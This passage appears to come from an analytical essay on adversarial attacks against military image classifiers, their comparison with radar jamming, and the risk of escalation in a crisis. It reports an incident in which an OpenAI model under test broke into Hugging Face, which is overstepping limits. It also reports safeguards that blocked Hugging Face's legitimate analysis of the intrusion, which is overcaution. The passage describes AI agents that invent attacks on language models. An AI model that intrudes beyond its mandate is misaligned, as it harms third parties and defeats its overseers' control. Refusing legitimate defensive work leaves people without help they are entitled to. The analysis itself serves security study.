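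People who use a machine-learning system may not know how far to trust it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes three stages in how people regard a new technology. They trust it too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and with experience their expectations come to match its real performance. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable information contradicted it. An analyst who trusts a classifier may likewise overlook a vehicle that it missed.

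Overconfidence is most dangerous when both sides have it. Suppose an attacker believes that an attack has an 80 per cent chance of working, while the defender believes it has a 10 per cent chance. They can't both be right, yet both go into the crisis expecting to win. Each side in a contest over radar can make the same mistake, but it can at least check its calculations against the signals it intercepts.

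Horowitz also gives reasons to expect armed forces to be cautious. They want systems that work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control over escalation. Horowitz's essay is mainly about nuclear weapons, where failure would do the most harm, so these reasons may apply less to a cheap drone. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the question.

Even an attacker who is realistic about the odds may want to act quickly. An attack that stops working once discovered is worth saving for something important, but an attacker who waits risks losing it if the defender retrains the model. Britain could keep Window in reserve for more than a year because the strips would still suit the Würzburg's wavelength. Someone holding an attack on a classifier has no such assurance and may prefer to use it immediately in a crisis. As RAND points out, a discovered attack works only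 once, which helps a defender in a long war but could make the opening of a war more dangerous.

### When AI agents attack and repair

AI agents are making it faster to invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that, without human help, devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) describes similar work on attacks that reveal whether a given record was in a model's training data. Both automate work that used to need experts, though neither concerns military image classifiers.

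The same kind of automation can speed up repair. In the drone example, agents that cut the response from 10 days to one would reduce the total from 31 days to 22, but the defender would still be unaware of the attack for 20 of them. Automation helps much more if it also rechecks the pictures. A second model that examined every picture, with an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting each hidden vehicle, would find at least one of the five on the first day 97 per cent of the time. If the second model shared the first one's weakness, it might never find any.

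Writers on computer security disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) expects attackers to benefit more, because their agents can keep trying after many failures while defenders struggle to predict how attacks will happen. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (August 2026), Maschmeyer expects attackers to gain only in the short term, while defenders are slow to adopt AI. Maschmeyer expects defenders to gain in the long term, because AI is good at detection and poor at deception and creativity.

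Maschmeyer's main example is the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model took 17,600 actions within four days, or about one every 20 seconds, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI agents. The incident is good evidence that hurried attacks on a network are easy to notice, but it has little bearing on deceiving a classifier, because a truck painted to fool one produces no stream of suspicious actions. The claim that AI lacks creativity also looks doubtful after *Claudini*, in which AI agents devised better attacks than people had.

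Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with Anthropic's models, the safeguards blocked the work, so the company had to use Chinese models that anyone can download. An armed force that expects agents to carry out its repairs should find out beforehand which models it can use for that work.

Maschmeyer warns that better automated defence could make some attackers more reckless. If defenders' models can learn to recognise an attacker's methods, the attacker may put everything into one massive operation before that happens. Retraining creates the same pressure to hurry, and faster repair would increase it.

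### Escalation in a crisis

In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) define strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear weapons. They warn that failures known from civilian AI, including those caused by poisoned data, could have lethal and escalatory effects in war.

Hoffman and Kim (2023), in CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, explain how this might happen:

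- An operation that uses AI, or interferes with the enemy's, has effects that nobody intended and starts an accidental escalation.
- A poorly trained or insecure system gives leaders false information, and they escalate without realising how the other side will see it.
- A government discovers that an enemy has compromised one of its AI systems. It no longer knows which of its forces it can rely on, and if war seems close, it may decide to strike first.

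The comparison with electronic warfare matters most when a compromise is discovered. A radar usually works again when the jamming stops, and its engineers can measure whether it does. A government that finds its model compromised can't fully settle its doubts by testing, so they may last through the crisis. Hoffman and Kim observe that leaders adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty, but that adopting it also creates a new kind of uncertainty for them.

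Gathering information can be dangerous too. Hoffman argued in 2021 that attackers will want to break into an enemy's networks early to study its models, and that defenders will want to break in to learn what attacks to prepare for. The victim can't easily tell which purpose an intruder has. By contrast, much of the intelligence on a radar comes from listening to its signals from outside, which is far less provocative. Hoffman's argument concerns automated defences for computer networks, so it applies best to military models that an enemy can reach through a network.

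Later work supports part of this concern. In Kunertova's study, experts at a workshop considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-enabled drones. They favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare as the first responses, and thought that targets, damage and casualties would matter more than whether the attacker had used AI. Kunertova considers it most plausible that the risks of military AI will remain manageable, but also concludes that speed, autonomy and opacity can make unintended escalation more likely.

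These findings don't contradict Hoffman and Kim, because the workshop discussed an AI attack that worked as its owner intended, while Hoffman and Kim's scenarios involve systems that fail or that a government suddenly stops trusting. There is no public record of an attack on a learned classifier causing a crisis to escalate, so their warning is plausible but untested.

Several of these writers recommend restraint or communication between rivals. Lohn argues that the United States has the most to lose if AI is easy to attack, and might benefit from norms against attacking it. Hoffman and Kim recommend restraint in operations against AI systems that carry a significant risk of escalation. Compliance would be hard to verify, since a victim may not be able to tell an attack from a malfunction. Horowitz proposes that rivals agree to share information about incidents involving autonomous systems,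 modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. A government could then tell its rival that one of its drones had malfunctioned, although the rival would still have to decide whether to believe it.
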